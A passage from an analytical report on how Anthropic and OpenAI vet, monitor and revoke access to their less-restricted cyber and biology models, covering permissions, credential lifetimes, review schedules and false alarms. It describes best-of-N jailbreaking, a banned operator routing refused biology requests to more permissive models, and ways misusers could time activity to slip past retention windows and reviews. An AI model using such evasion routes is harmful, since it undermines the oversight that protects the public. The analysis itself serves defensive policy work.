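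| OpenAI's safeguards flagged the request or the account's recent activity | A safety message or the error `cyber_policy` |

OpenAI suggests that users test whether their access works by asking the model for a working exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in the web software React Server Components, and running it only on a local machine. In OpenAI's example of success, the model builds a small demonstration in which the attack works on a vulnerable version and fails on a patched one. In its example of a refusal, the model declines to build the exploit but offers a tool for checking whether a system is vulnerable.

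A refusal can come from a wrong setting, an old key or a limit that still applies after approval. An ordinary response doesn't prove that Daybreak is on, and a model can be missing from the API's list even though the customer can use it. OpenAI therefore asks customers to check the account, project, key, model name and switch before they contact support. An engineer can check some of these herself, but she may need a workspace owner for the role and an API owner for the project. If she has a serious flaw to investigate before the weekend, she might reasonably give up and use another tool.

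### Where the limits leak

Access is least targeted on Anthropic's Team plan, where a payroll clerk gets the same reduced safeguards as a security engineer. Anthropic limits the risk by offering Team customers only its lowest access tier. It also tells them not to serve their own customers from that organisation without separate approval, because they can't reserve part of it for internal work.

Roles can be nearly as coarse if people hold several of them. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that permissions add up, so a person has a feature if one role turns it on, even if another turns it off. A role left on "Default" follows the workspace setting. If the workspace setting for Daybreak is on and a contractor has an older role left on Default, adding a new role with Daybreak turned off doesn't remove the contractor's access. This is why OpenAI's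 instruction to turn the workspace default off first is important.

Claude Enterprise also adds permissions together, which Anthropic says is deliberate, so that companies can build special access on top of a basic role. This is convenient for most features but rather awkward for sensitive access, because an administrator cannot exclude one person by adding a restriction and has to find every role that gives that person access.

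OpenAI and Anthropic both provide tools that show where a member's access comes from. OpenAI's administrators can test a member's access to models and see which settings produce it. Anthropic's "View effective role" shows a member's capabilities, administrative permissions and connectors (links to other services), and the role that grants each one. It may not show who has a cyber grant, because those grants are in the role editor's section for models.

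Some people can also widen their own access. In Claude Enterprise, anyone allowed to manage identity and access can edit roles, including their own, and Anthropic advises companies to reserve that permission for trusted administrators. In ChatGPT Enterprise, an owner can let group managers edit the roles assigned to their groups. If two groups share a role, a manager who changes it for one changes it for both. For its API, OpenAI notes that an organisation-level role can give access to all the organisation's projects, so a company that limits who belongs to its security project could overlook someone with such a role.

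An API key identifies a project, not the person using it. If five engineers run their requests through one internal tool, OpenAI may see only the tool. Their company can add a `safety_identifier`, a label unique to each user. This does not stop an unapproved colleague from using the tool, but it helps OpenAI tell one person's activity from another's. Without these labels, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation over one person's suspicious activity.

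Changes to any of these settings also take time to take effect. OpenAI allows up to 5 minutes for ordinary changes to ChatGPT roles, and about 10 minutes for Daybreak changes in a workspace. Changes to an API project or an address allowlist can take about 15 minutes, as can changes to roles in Claude Enterprise. The delay is a minor nuisance for a new user, but it matters more when an administrator is removing someone who has left or shutting out an intruder. A stolen credential that sends one request a second could send 900 in 15 minutes, so the administrator should also cancel the credential itself.

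### An example with 400 employees

Suppose a company has 400 employees with accounts, including a red team of 12 and three administrators who are not on that team. Each employee sends 50 requests a day, and each red team member needs reduced safeguards for 10 of their 50.

| Type of grant | People who can reach reduced safeguards | Requests a day with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide | 400 | 20,000 |
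| Workspace | 15 | 600 |
| Workspace, with a switch for each request | 15 | 120 |

The 15 people are the 12 testers and the three administrators, who could give themselves access. The table is based on the assumption that the testers do all their work in the special workspace and that the administrators send nothing from it.

Granting access to a workspace instead of the whole organisation excludes 385 people, about 96% of the company. Adding a switch excludes nobody else but cuts the number of requests with reduced safeguards by four fifths. The switch's effect on risk is harder to judge, because an intruder who takes over a tester's account could turn it on.

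The company could not get organisation-wide access for red-team work from Anthropic. Its 400 employees would exceed the cap of 75, and the Team plan, which covers everybody, does not offer the red-team tier. It could get organisation-wide access through Defense Access, which has no default cap.

A careless role assignment could undo much of the benefit of the narrower grant. Suppose the 12 testers belong to a security group of 40, and an administrator turns on reduced safeguards for the whole group. To exclude the other 28, the administrator gives them a second role with the setting off. Because permissions from different roles add up, all 40 still have access. Including the three administrators, 43 people can use reduced safeguards instead of the intended 15. The administrator should instead create a group for the 12 testers and assign the permission only to that group.

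If the same company gets Specialized Access through the Console, its 12 testers and three administrators use 15 of the 25 seats. Ten more administrators would fill the remaining seats, and an eleventh would cut off all 12 testers until somebody gave up a seat.

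## Time limits and repeated vetting

An engineer with a seat in the right workspace can still lose access if her login session ends, her script's credential expires, or the developer retires the model she was using. The approval itself could also have an end date. These limits are independent, so a hospital that replaces its credentials every week may still depend on a judgement the developer made months ago about whether to trust it.

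| Clock | What ends | A current rule | How the user continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login session | A person's sign-in | Claude Enterprise administrators can set a limit of 1 to 28 days | Signs in again |
| Credential | A program's key or token | Under Anthropic's Defense Access, API keys last seven days at most until 15 December 2026 | Gets a new key or token |
| Approval | The developer's decision that the holder qualifies | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes an end date for cyber approvals | Does nothing |
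| Model | The supply of one model | OpenAI removes GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 | Moves to another model that the approval covers |

### Sessions and credentials

By default, people who keep using Claude stay signed in. Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings* explains how an administrator can instead limit sessions to 1, 7, 14 or 28 days in Claude Enterprise, or to 1, 3 or 7 days in the Console. Everyone has to sign in again when their session reaches the limit, however active they have been. The limit also applies to sessions that are already open, so an administrator who suspects a stolen session can set it to one day and immediately end every session older than that. A stolen session less than a day old would stay open until it reached the limit.

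Someone who belongs to several organisations has one session across all of them, and the shortest limit applies. A consultant whose own firm allows 28 days must sign in every seven days if a client's organisation has a seven-day limit.

OpenAI shortens sessions for accounts with Advanced Account Security, the set of login protections that individual Daybreak users must turn on. This gives an intruder less time to use a stolen device or session. But a fresh login only confirms that somebody has the right password or security key, so the developer learns nothing about what the engineer is now working on.

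Programs use their own credentials, most often API keys. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a person who creates a key in the Console can set it to expire after 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or a custom period, or let it last indefinitely. An organisation can set a maximum lifetime, which removes the indefinite option. Nobody can change a key's lifetime after the key is created or reactivate an expired key.

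Anthropic emails the key's creator one day before a seven-day key expires, and sends no warning for keys with shorter lifetimes. If the creator is on leave that day, a script that checks the hospital's code every night could stop with an authentication error.

Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in this tier and will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, a login check that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. The ban covers even a key that lasts three hours. One passage describes it as a ban on "static or long-lived" keys, but Anthropic describes all its API keys as static secrets, and its instructions for administrators rule out API keys altogether after that date.

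Anthropic's rules for its two higher tiers, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are harder to reconcile. Applicants must attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console set-up instructions require keys to be off. Both rules were still on the same page as of 2 December 2026. A Console customer should plan to work without keys, because the workspace stays inactive until keys are off. The weekly replacement rule may be meant for keys elsewhere in the organisation, or it may be left over from an earlier version of the rules.

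Anthropic recommends replacing keys with the system described in its *Workload Identity Federation*. A customer's login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, gives a program a signed statement of its identity. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the details with rules the customer's administrator has set. If they match, Anthropic returns a temporary token for the program to send with its requests. Anthropic's software library first tries to fetch a new token two minutes before the old one expires, so no one has to replace it by hand.

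A token lasts an hour by default, and the administrator can choose any lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. It can't last more than twice the time left on the identity statement, unless that would be less than the one-minute minimum. If the administrator allows an hour but the statement has only ten minutes left, the token lasts 20 minutes.

If a thief copies a credential at a random point in its lifetime, a seven-day key has three and a half days left on average, and a one-hour token has half an hour. At one request a second, the thief could send about 302,000 requests with the key and 1,800 with the token. Short-lived tokens lose most of this advantage if the thief controls the hospital's server, which can keep fetching new ones. Anthropic also warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain, such as a cloud password that lets someone obtain new identity statements, can undermine the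 protection.

A team that switches to tokens should remove its old key from the program's settings. If Anthropic's software finds both, it uses the key, so a program can seem to be using tokens while it still depends on the key. The team would discover the mistake only when the key expired or Anthropic stopped accepting it.

### When the developer retires the model

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, giving 88 days' notice. Customers who already have approval can use it until then. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" when it is scheduled for removal but still available, and lists the removal date in the `shutdown_date` field of the API's model list.

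OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Customers request GPT-5.5-Cyber as `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`, which suggests that the preview terms apply, so they got much more warning than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI can also shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, and it seems more likely to need that exception for a model it has trained to refuse less.

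OpenAI recommends a specific replacement for most retiring models, but for GPT-5.5-Cyber it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on the customer's other approvals. Organisations with Daybreak Red can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, without a new review.

A customer with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber but not to Red would apparently have to apply for Red to keep using a cyber model, and individuals can't apply. For such a customer, GPT-5.5-Cyber's retirement works much like an expiry date on the approval. OpenAI's notice covers only the API, although some existing customers also use GPT-5.5-Cyber in Codex.

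Developers can also retire ordinary models quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex alongside its first cyber programme in February 2026 and will shut it down on 1 April 2027, less than 14 months later. If other models last about as long, an approval for one named model would run out after roughly a year even without an end date. Anthropic's cyber approvals extend to new models, so they can outlast any particular model.

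### Approvals without an end date

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an end date for cyber approvals or a schedule for reviewing them, though Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic's approval email to Fintable in September 2026 mentioned continued monitoring but gave no expiry date or instructions for renewal. An administrator who needs certainty can check the programme terms, which members accept when they apply and can download from the Verification Portal.

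OpenAI's cyber contract refers to "the term in which TAC is used" (TAC stands for Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme's earlier name), and its biology contract refers to "the term in which the Program is used". Neither contract specifies the length of the term. OpenAI's guide to the Rosalind models gives no end date for either tier. US university laboratories apply for Rosalind through a separate Academic Plan with different eligibility and verification requirements, so they should look for any time limit in the plan's own terms. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also has its own eligibility criteria, which cannot be reliably inferred from the cyber rules.

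Academic offers can have a time limit that ends a subsidy without changing which safeguards apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, for example, gives approved researchers three free Plus seats for up to 12 months.

The public rules of Anthropic's cyber programme don't mention recertification, though Anthropic plans for repeated checks in at least one other business relationship. Its *Claude Partner Network Agreement* covers the accuracy of what partners state in their application and "in any subsequent recertification". The cyber programme's age may explain the difference, since its oldest approvals date from April 2026 and even an annual review would not yet be due.

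Developers are most likely to review a holder again when the holder asks for a higher tier or for a model that needs separate approval. This focuses vetting on the most sensitive access, but a holder who never asks for more may keep the original access for years without another review.

### Reported changes, new documents and transfers

OpenAI relies partly on its customers, whose contracts require them to report material changes to what they said in their applications. The hospital would probably have to tell OpenAI if another company bought it, or if its security team began testing equipment for other hospitals.

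OpenAI asks for notice of "material changes", but it treats an unreported change to any information as a material breach. The person who signs the form also promises to write immediately if they learn that an answer is no longer accurate. A cautious customer would therefore report even a new contact person.

This duty is useful with honest customers who keep good records. It is much weaker with the customers OpenAI has most reason to worry about, because a company that has started selling its access won't report it. Even an honest company can forget a form that someone filled in a year earlier, especially if that person has changed jobs.

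Both contracts also let OpenAI require further documents or assurances as a condition of continued access, and OpenAI tells biology applicants to expect such requests "throughout the access period". OpenAI can therefore re-vet anybody at any time. But because there is no schedule, customers cannot tell when a request will come, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI makes such requests regularly or hardly ever.

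Customers do some of the repeated checking themselves. In its biology contract, OpenAI lists periodic access reviews as an example of a basic control against misuse by insiders, but does not specify how often to hold them. The same part of the contract calls for a named person to oversee access to the programme and for notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse or unauthorised access. A laboratory can probably spot a researcher who has changed projects sooner than OpenAI can, but it is less likely to report misuse by its own management.

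After approval, OpenAI still checks that individual Daybreak users keep a suitable plan and a physical security key, and it can withdraw approval if they don't. The key protects the account from thieves, but neither requirement shows whether the account's owner still does legitimate security work.

When Anthropic redesigned its cyber programme in October 2026, it moved existing members to the new tiers without requiring them to reapply. This included the Project Glasswing members who went to Specialized Access, the most closely reviewed tier. Anthropic said they needed no reapproval "for current models", so it could still require reapproval for a later model.

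Moving members automatically avoided interrupting defenders' work and spared reviewers a large batch of applications. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but in early December decisions were taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. If Anthropic had put about 200 Glasswing members through the same queue in October, new applicants would have waited even longer.

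Because older models stayed under their old terms, a security team might have to stop using API keys for Mythos 5.1 while still using them for an older Opus model. The old terms should matter less as Anthropic retires those models, but they have no end date of their own.

An organisation that already has Daybreak approval may not need to fill in a new form during onboarding if its OpenAI contact confirms this. That is sensible when the organisation is only changing its settings, but earlier approval is a weaker reason to skip a review if the organisation's ownership or work has changed since.

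### Systems that check people again

Approvals in older access systems expire. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government to work with select agents, which are bacteria, viruses and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Anyone with access to these agents also needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. Under the select agent regulations (42 CFR Part 73), the laboratory's registration and each person's approval last three years at most. Personal approvals could last five years until the government shortened the limit in 2012.

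A person can pass the first check and later become ineligible, for example after being indicted for a serious crime. Federal law bars people under such an indictment from access to select agents, along with fugitives, unlawful users of controlled drugs and some others.

Between three-year reviews, the regulations require a laboratory to apply to amend its registration before it adds a new agent or replaces the official responsible for compliance. Laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents must also keep assessing their staff between federal checks. OpenAI requires customers to report some similar changes, but not to get permission first.

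The US government's security clearance system shows the risk of relying only on checks made years apart. The government traditionally reinvestigated holders of Top Secret clearances every five years, Secret every ten and Confidential every 15. In September 2013, a contractor with a Secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him twice since he received the clearance, but his next scheduled investigation was years away.

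*Suitability and Security Processes Review* (Office of Management and Budget, 2014), which President Obama ordered, recommended a faster move to continuous evaluation, in which automated systems search relevant records between investigations. It reported on an Army pilot covering 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. For 731 of them (21.7%), the Army found previously unreported damaging information that had arisen since their last investigation. In 99 cases (about 3%), the information was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke the person's clearance.

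The pilot is good evidence that problems accumulate between scheduled investigations. It does not measure how much harm earlier discovery prevented, and its rates would not carry over to AI programmes, which have different access holders and different reasons for disqualifying them.

By October 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting. Automated systems check criminal, terrorism, financial and public records, and staff assess whether an alert is valid before they investigate further. Continuous vetting has replaced periodic reinvestigations, but clearance holders still have to update their background questionnaire every five years.

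AI developers can often monitor a customer's work, which is more direct than searching for debts or arrests. However, they don't have the government's routine access to criminal records, and a customer's prompts may not reveal that the company has a new owner. Monitoring is also harder when a customer has zero data retention.

### The value of a review schedule

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much scheduled reviews would add to monitoring. Suppose a holder becomes unfit at a random moment, and the developer reviews every holder every *T* months and always detects the problem at the review. The time until the next review is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T* months, so the unfit holder keeps access for an average of *T*/2 months, or six months with annual reviews.

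Suppose warning signals, such as a monitoring alert or news of a change of ownership, arrive at a constant rate of λ per month once the holder is unfit. The average wait for a signal is 1/λ months. If the developer ends access as soon as a signal arrives, the gap lasts until the signal or the next review, whichever comes first.

After *t* months, the chance that the next review has not yet happened is 1 − *t*/*T*, and the chance that no signal has arrived is e^(−λ*t*). If reviews and signals are independent, the chance that the holder still has access is the product of the two. Adding up that chance over every moment from 0 to *T* (integrating it) gives the average gap:

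(1/λ)[1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*)]

With annual reviews and an average signal delay of six months, λ*T* is 2 and the average gap is about 3.4 months. The table gives the average gap in months for other schedules.

| Time between reviews | No signals | Signals after 6 months on average | Signals after 24 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
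| 36 months | 18.0 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| No scheduled review | No limit | 6.0 | 24.0 |

The bottom row shows a programme with no scheduled reviews, where the gap depends entirely on the signals. Annual reviews shorten the gap by about 2.6 months if signals take six months on average, and by almost 19 months if they take two years. Scheduled reviews are therefore most useful for holders the developer cannot monitor well, who may include some customers with zero data retention.

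Frequent reviews make signals less important but take more work. With quarterly reviews, six-month signals reduce the average gap only from 1.5 to 1.3 months. Reviewing about 200 organisations annually would require roughly 17 reviews a month, while reviewing them quarterly would require about 67. Annual reviews seem a reasonable starting point for the most sensitive tiers, where developers already examine each organisation closely. For individual researchers in a lower tier, briefly confirming their details might be enough unless something has changed.

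It is optimistic to assume that every review succeeds. Suppose each review has only a 50% chance of detecting an unfit holder, independently of earlier reviews. An unfit holder then passes one review on average before being detected, so without signals the average gap under annual reviews grows from 6 months to 18. A quick form that misses most problems could be less useful than a slower review held half as often.

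The formula also does not account for deliberate timing. A dishonest holder who knows the schedule can wait until just after a review, which makes the gap closer to *T* than to *T*/2. Unannounced checks would make this harder. Signals also may not arrive at a constant rate, since a careful holder could behave normally for months and then misuse the model in a single afternoon.

Even monthly reviews might not limit the harm from a stolen account, because a thief could do all the damage in one day. Short-lived credentials and monitoring suit that threat better than re-vetting, which is more useful for catching slow changes, such as a security firm gradually taking on clients it would once have refused.

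Finally, the calculation leaves out the burden on holders who remain fit. They have to gather documents for every review, and if approval ends automatically on the due date, a slow reviewer could cut off a hospital during an attack. A developer could reduce that risk by letting access continue while a review is late, if the holder sent the documents on time and no warning signal has arrived.

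## Revocation, appeal and restored access

A developer can end a grant before its next scheduled review if it sees a warning sign. Suppose the hospital engineer's account asks for 40 exploits between midnight and one in the morning. She may be clearing a backlog before a deadline, or someone may have stolen her password. The developer has to notice the requests, find out which explanation is right, decide whether to suspend her access in the meantime, tell her, and consider her side if she objects.

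Anthropic and OpenAI document parts of this sequence and leave the rest to their own judgement.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Automated flags, its enforcement team, partners and public sources | Automated monitoring and reports from customers |
| Review | Approved staff may read flagged conversations | May ask the customer for documents or assurances |
| Temporary limit | Suspension | Suspension, a temporary limit or a switch to a fallback model |
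| Decision | At its sole discretion | At its sole discretion |
| Notice | No published procedure for programme access | A revocation notice to individual users, with instructions |
| Way back | Appeals against account bans; new applications after a refusal | New applications after some removals, without a guarantee |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* gives the fullest account of the early steps. Investigators review what a user did and how, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts involved. They use the findings to improve safeguards and, where relevant, share them with governments and other partners. This process applies to misuse by any user, and Anthropic has not published a separate one for people it has vetted.

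### How much the developers leave open

Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to its cyber programme at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The one specific ground it names for removal is serving customers through a service or product it hasn't approved.

OpenAI's power is broader. Its cyber and biology contracts let it take any action that it considers, in its sole discretion, necessary for the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". OpenAI could therefore end a hospital's access without a refund if it decided the access itself was too risky, even if the hospital had broken no rules.

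Neither company publishes how strong the evidence must be, how long a review may take, or when a warning is enough. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detection thresholds would show attackers how much they could do unnoticed. A developer may also need to act within minutes if an account is stolen. But it could promise to give a reason, decide within a week and have a different person hear the appeal without revealing its thresholds.

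Both companies can also narrow a grant instead of ending it. OpenAI may require further assurances before access continues, or make the customer accept new limits. The contracts don't list the possible limits, but the controls described earlier suggest several. OpenAI could withdraw Daybreak Red from the hospital but let it keep Daybreak Blue, or Anthropic could move a team from Red Team Access to Defense Access. Either company could close only the project where the problem arose.

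Narrowing a grant works well when the problem is local, such as one careless tester or one leaked key. It makes less sense when the developer concludes that the organisation lied in its application, because the developer would still be relying on a customer it considers dishonest. Neither company has published an example of a grant it narrowed after misuse, so it is hard to know how often they do this.

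Users are more likely to face a temporary limit than a formal decision. OpenAI may slow or block a request, or send it to a fallback model, and tell the user that it has temporarily limited access to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. Approved users who think OpenAI has blocked clearly defensive work can send Support the request's ID, the time and a short description with the secrets removed. Users can't tell from the message whether the limit is a passing precaution or the start of a review that could end their trusted access.

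### Reports from customers

Customers must report some problems themselves. The biology contract requires them to tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse or compromise of their programme access, or any violation of the terms. The cyber contract requires them to give notice "immediately" once they know of, or reasonably suspect, unauthorised access or use, including use for an unapproved purpose.

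Read literally, the 24-hour rule is strict, because the 24 hours run from the suspected event rather than from its discovery. A laboratory that learns on Monday that an account was misused on Friday is already late. The rule also covers "any terms violations", with no exception for trivial ones. OpenAI may well apply the clause more leniently, but a laboratory's lawyers would have to plan for the literal reading.

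A customer that reports a problem also takes a risk, because it is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials and its report could lead OpenAI to suspend its access. OpenAI promises no leniency for prompt reporting. A security manager who suspects a colleague shared a key might therefore prefer to replace it without telling OpenAI. OpenAI could encourage honest reports by saying that it will normally narrow or pause access rather than end it when a customer reports a problem promptly and helps fix it.

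### Why monitoring needs stored data

A developer that screens each request as it arrives and then discards it can catch a request that is dangerous by itself, but misses a pattern spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look like an isolated failure, but the attack becomes clear when the requests are viewed together.

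In other cases each request is innocent by itself. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing department would. Only the whole series of requests revealed an attempt to get around European trade controls.

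Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days on its "covered models", which include every Fable and Mythos model. It then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do.

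The deletion date protects customers but limits what investigators can review. If a misuser spreads a project over three months and the activity isn't flagged until the end, Anthropic will already have deleted the data from the first two months. A careful misuser could exploit this by working slowly.

By default, Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention and human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. This is a little odd, because they are the organisations whose conversations Anthropic can examine least. Presumably Anthropic trusts them because it has already exempted them from retention.

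In the cyber programme, the exemption from conversation storage covers internal work only. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the exemption for Fable models as temporary. Classifiers still screen each request, and Anthropic may change or withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. A holder that lost the exemption, such as a hospital, would keep the model but would have to let Anthropic store its conversations.

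#### Monitoring data the developer doesn't hold

Anthropic plans to replace the temporary exemption with a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems will search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff will review them. Banks, hospitals and law firms had asked for this because strict rules govern who may see their records.

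This design suits cases of a stolen password or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop both and knows its own staff. The hospital's security manager could phone the engineer to ask whether she had been awake at midnight. The design is much less suited to a dishonest company, since the reviewers would work for the company under suspicion. Anthropic's enforcement systems continue to cover customers with zero data retention during the transition, but Anthropic has not explained what it would do if a customer dismissed a serious flag under the new system.

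OpenAI is developing something similar, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers judge each interaction alone, whereas the new system looks for patterns across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

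OpenAI says Daybreak customers don't get zero data retention automatically. Those who have it for an API project generally also need Private Safety Processing, according to OpenAI's onboarding guide. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some misuse appears only across many requests, but they disagree about who should hold the data, and this affects what happens after a flag. An Anthropic reviewer with retained data can read the 40 midnight requests and see that they all concern the hospital's own servers. An OpenAI reviewer who receives only a signal may know that something looks wrong but not what the engineer asked. The decision would then depend on the signal's accuracy or on whether the hospital agrees to show its records.

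### The researchers Anthropic cut off

The same September report describes five cases in which Anthropic banned scientists, or services they used, over work that could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic thinks it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

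The banned users appear to have held ordinary accounts without exemptions. They hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its models where they worked, and Anthropic mentions no grant in any of the cases. In August, Anthropic still described trusted access to frontier biology as a gap it meant to close. The bans are good evidence of how Anthropic detects misuse and how easily a banned user returns, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a laboratory it had vetted.

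The best-documented case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, meaning research that alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the proposal, Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

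Anthropic found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic banned all associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other affected AI laboratories.

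The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator also changed the software so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. In September Anthropic was still banning accounts as it found them.

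Also in May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on its stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The safeguards had therefore limited the damage before any ban.

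A third account was a relay shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier didn't block it, because the proposal focused on making a virus weaker. Anthropic traced some of the relay's logins to infrastructure also used by accounts that were already banned.

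The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge new compounds, so it let most of this work through. Anthropic banned the researchers in May for using Claude from unsupported regions.

Location is much easier to prove than an intention to build a weapon, because the same research can lead to a dangerous toxin or a promising painkiller. But location would not be a ground for revoking a vetted laboratory's access if the laboratory is in a country that Anthropic serves. To end that laboratory's grant, Anthropic would have to judge the research or find that the laboratory had broken some other term, such as by working outside its approved purpose.

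A user's link to an institution is also weak evidence of misuse unless reviewers look at the content of the user's activity. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it had banned everyone because of their employer, most of the people affected would have been doing ordinary work, although the service wasn't available to them.

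Anthropic concludes that developers should offer frontier biology only through trusted-user programmes, with checks on accounts and institutions and some data retention. The cases support the argument that a classifier alone cannot settle dual-use questions. They are weaker evidence for retention, because Anthropic selected them, has a commercial interest in defending its own retention rule, and doesn't report what it would have missed without stored data. The chikungunya platform, which used zero data retention, is still a concrete example of the problem that retention is meant to address.

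#### Stolen credentials

The report's cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The report doesn't mention exemptions in these cases or in the biology cases. In one case that is still relevant to exemption holders, criminals broke into several companies, stole some of their keys for AI services, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

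Three weeks is a long time for a stolen credential to keep working. A key that expired after seven days would have cut off the thieves at least two weeks earlier, even if no one had noticed the theft. They could then have stolen another key if they still had access to the victim's systems.

Banning accounts is least effective when the user can easily make more. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Revocation should work better in exemption programmes, because somebody who loses a grant needs another verified identity or organisation to get it back. This does not apply to somebody who steals a vetted company's key, because they can use it without being verified themselves.

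### When most flags are wrong

A monitoring system that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms, because misusers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a programme and 10 of them misuse it. If monitoring flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else, it flags 9 misusers and about 100 people who did not misuse their access.

It flags 9 of the 10 misusers. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 people, which is about 100. Of the roughly 109 people flagged, only 9 are misusers, so the chance that a flagged person is misusing the model is:

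(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

If the developer revoked access automatically after every flag, it would remove 9 misusers and about 100 honest people, and miss one misuser. For even half of the flagged people to be misusers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

These figures are invented because neither company publishes its rates, but the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Exemption holders may cause more false alarms than ordinary users, since a penetration tester's daily work looks like an attack.

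A human reviewer can correct many of the mistakes. In announcing its enterprise safeguards, Anthropic said that a reviewer adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Suppose a review takes two days, clears 95% of the honest people and confirms 90% of the misusers. The table compares three ways to respond to the 109 flags.

| Response to a flag | Honest people who lose the grant | Honest people paused for two days, then cleared | Misusers removed | Flagged misusers with access during the review |
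|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke automatically | 100 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Suspend, then review | 5 | 95 | 8 | 0 |
| Review while access continues | 5 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Suspension followed by review keeps 95 honest people from losing their grants, but it also restores access to the one misuser whose misuse the review fails to confirm. Anthropic's current figures are seven days before a refused applicant can reapply and two days for a Defense Access decision. If everybody who lost a grant faced both waits, honest people would lose about 900 days of access under automatic revocation. They would lose about 245 days under suspension and review, with two days for each of 100 people and nine more for each of the five removed by mistake.

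If access stays on during the review, honest people lose only the 45 days lost by those five, but nine misusers get two more days. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the misusers could do in that time. An engineer who has asked one ambiguous question could reasonably keep her access while a reviewer looks at it. If requests made with her key suddenly come from another continent, the developer should suspend the key at once, because it has probably been stolen and a phone call can settle whether it was.

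The developer can also suspend the exemption without suspending the account. The hospital engineer would go back to standard safeguards for two days, which would stop her from validating the flaw but let her write the patch. This makes a false alarm less harmful, so the developer can justify acting on weaker evidence.

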